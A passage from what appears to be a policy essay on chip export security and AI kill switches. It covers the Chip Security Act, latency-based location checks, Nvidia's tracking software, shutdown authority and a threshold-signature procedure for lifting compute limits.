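- **No kill switch.** Nothing in the text directs the department to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which restricts where a chip will work.
- **Exceptions.** The rules do not apply to chips in the United States. The department may also waive them if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness and meet certain other conditions, after giving Congress 30 days' notice.

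One provision would require the department, within two years and annually for three years after that, to study ways to prevent tampering and estimate what it would cost to defeat them at scale. Designers of limiters need that estimate to judge whether removing a limit would be worth the expense, though the department could put some of its findings in a classified annex.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would cost the government $12 million through 2031, the equivalent of ten extra full-time employees. Ten employees seems very few to oversee millions of chips, although companies would do most of the checking.

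In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who admits having no legal expertise, points out that the committee's version allows a year for the first requirement, compared with 180 days in the original bill. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years. Rehman also objects that the text calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, which could give owners time to move chips before the auditors arrive. Baker's advice on inspections supports this criticism, and the June version still uses the word "periodic". The Commerce Department could fix this in its regulations.

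### How a location check works

A chip can show roughly where it is by replying quickly to a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the signal took at most 2.5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 500 kilometres of the server and cannot be in mainland China.

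The chip's owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is near the server. A slow reply may mean only that the network is busy. The chip also has to sign the reply with a key that never leaves it, or another machine near the server could answer in its place. The method fails in a data centre with no outside connection, where inspectors would have to visit instead.

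Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025, can report the location of chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the customer installs an open-source program on its servers, and the program sends data about the GPUs to a cloud service run by Nvidia. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, attestation also confirms that the hardware is genuine. Jacobs writes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the program cannot disable a GPU or change how it behaves.

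Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool was voluntary at first, so a smuggler could decline to install it. Nvidia then required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would also require the tool at some overseas companies that specialise in renting out AI computing. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia would also check customers' sites after delivery.

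That is only about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, announced no penalties. A chip's location also does not show who is using it, since a company in China can rent chips in Malaysia.

The new policy is consistent with Nvidia's promise never to build a kill switch, but less consistent with its 2025 argument that such software is acceptable because customers choose to use it. Nvidia can now pressure a customer without a circuit, by refusing to sell it more chips. This has no effect on a customer that already has all the chips it needs.

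### Foster's stricter bill

The Chip Security Act gives nobody a way to switch off a chip that a location check finds in the wrong country. Foster, who co-sponsors the Act, wants to add one. In 2025 he told Reuters that he planned a bill to make regulators track exported chips and stop any chip without a proper export licence from starting. The Chip Security Act covers only the tracking. According to Infobae, he intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced processors and make each processor verify its licence before connecting.

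Foster's party won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, which may improve the bill's chances. Foster has not yet made clear who would sign the licences, how long they would last or what would happen to chips already sold. If only the Commerce Department could sign the licences, every objection about coercion would apply in full.

### Who would order a shutdown

Recent proposals for AI kill switches raise the same question about authority. The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced AI to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. Because it includes throttling, the bill covers limiters as well as off-switches. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* reports that it was still in committee in September 2026. That month, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an order to advance the creation of an AI kill switch.

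The person who gives an order and the person who can carry it out may work for different organisations. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that whoever has technical control of a shutdown mechanism may be neither the AI's developer nor its owner. For example, a cloud company might control the power to the chips while a network company controls the connections. Some proposals would let government officials order a shutdown, but they would first have to find out where the incident started, which mechanism would stop it with the least disruption, and whom to call.

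Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers it dangerously unclear who would order an AI shutdown, what would be shut off and when this would be justified. Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI told Hall that the people responsible may also have to decide before they have all the facts. Michael Vermeer of RAND added that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, because a shutdown costs them money and helps their competitors.

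Temporary orders could make it easier to decide quickly. For example, any two of five key holders might be able to slow a group of chips for 72 hours, after which the chips would return to normal unless a third holder agreed to extend the slowdown. With the earlier 5% chance of theft per share, thieves would have a 2.3% chance each year of being able to issue such an order, compared with 0.1% for an order that needs three signatures. The higher risk may be acceptable for a brief slowdown, but not for a permanent shutdown or for lifting a limit.

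### Lifting a limit legitimately

Suppose that a hospital has 64 accelerators held at 20% of full speed, and wants to run them at full speed for 90 days to train a model on its own scans. A sound procedure would have six steps:

1. **Request.** The hospital lists the chips by identity number and states how far it wants to lift the limit, for what purpose and until when.
2. **Evidence.** It supplies attestation reports from the chips, a list of the people who will have access, and the results of any tests with the limit off, which need separate containment.
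3. **New safety case.** The old safety case covered the limited system, so the hospital writes another for the system at full speed. Reviewers with no stake in the project check it. The safety case also names the observations that would cancel the permission.
4. **Signatures.** Each key holder reads the case separately and checks that the file to be signed matches the request. The permission names the 64 chips and expires after 90 days.
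5. **Staged release.** Four chips run at full speed for a week, then 16, then all 64. If something goes wrong early, most of the chips are still limited.
6. **Record.** The authoriser publishes what it permitted, who signed and why. It also records refusals, so that the hospital can challenge one.

The authoriser should have to answer within a fixed time, because otherwise it could withhold permission by never replying. The hospital is also less likely to look for an unofficial way around the limit if the official process is reasonably quick.

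The record has to be hard to falsify. Each entry could include a hash of the entry before it, so that changing an old entry makes every later hash wrong. Chips could also reject any permission that lacks proof of being in the public record. A thief with three shares could then still lift a limit, but the permission would have to appear in the public record.

This procedure suits chips, because a permission can expire and the limit can return, but not model weights that leave the developer's servers, because nobody can recall an unlocked copy. A developer who wants to give a virology laboratory access to a restricted ability should keep the weights and lift the filter only for that laboratory's accounts. If the laboratory has to hold the weights itself, the reviewers should treat the decision as permanent and ask for evidence that the model would be safe with no limit.
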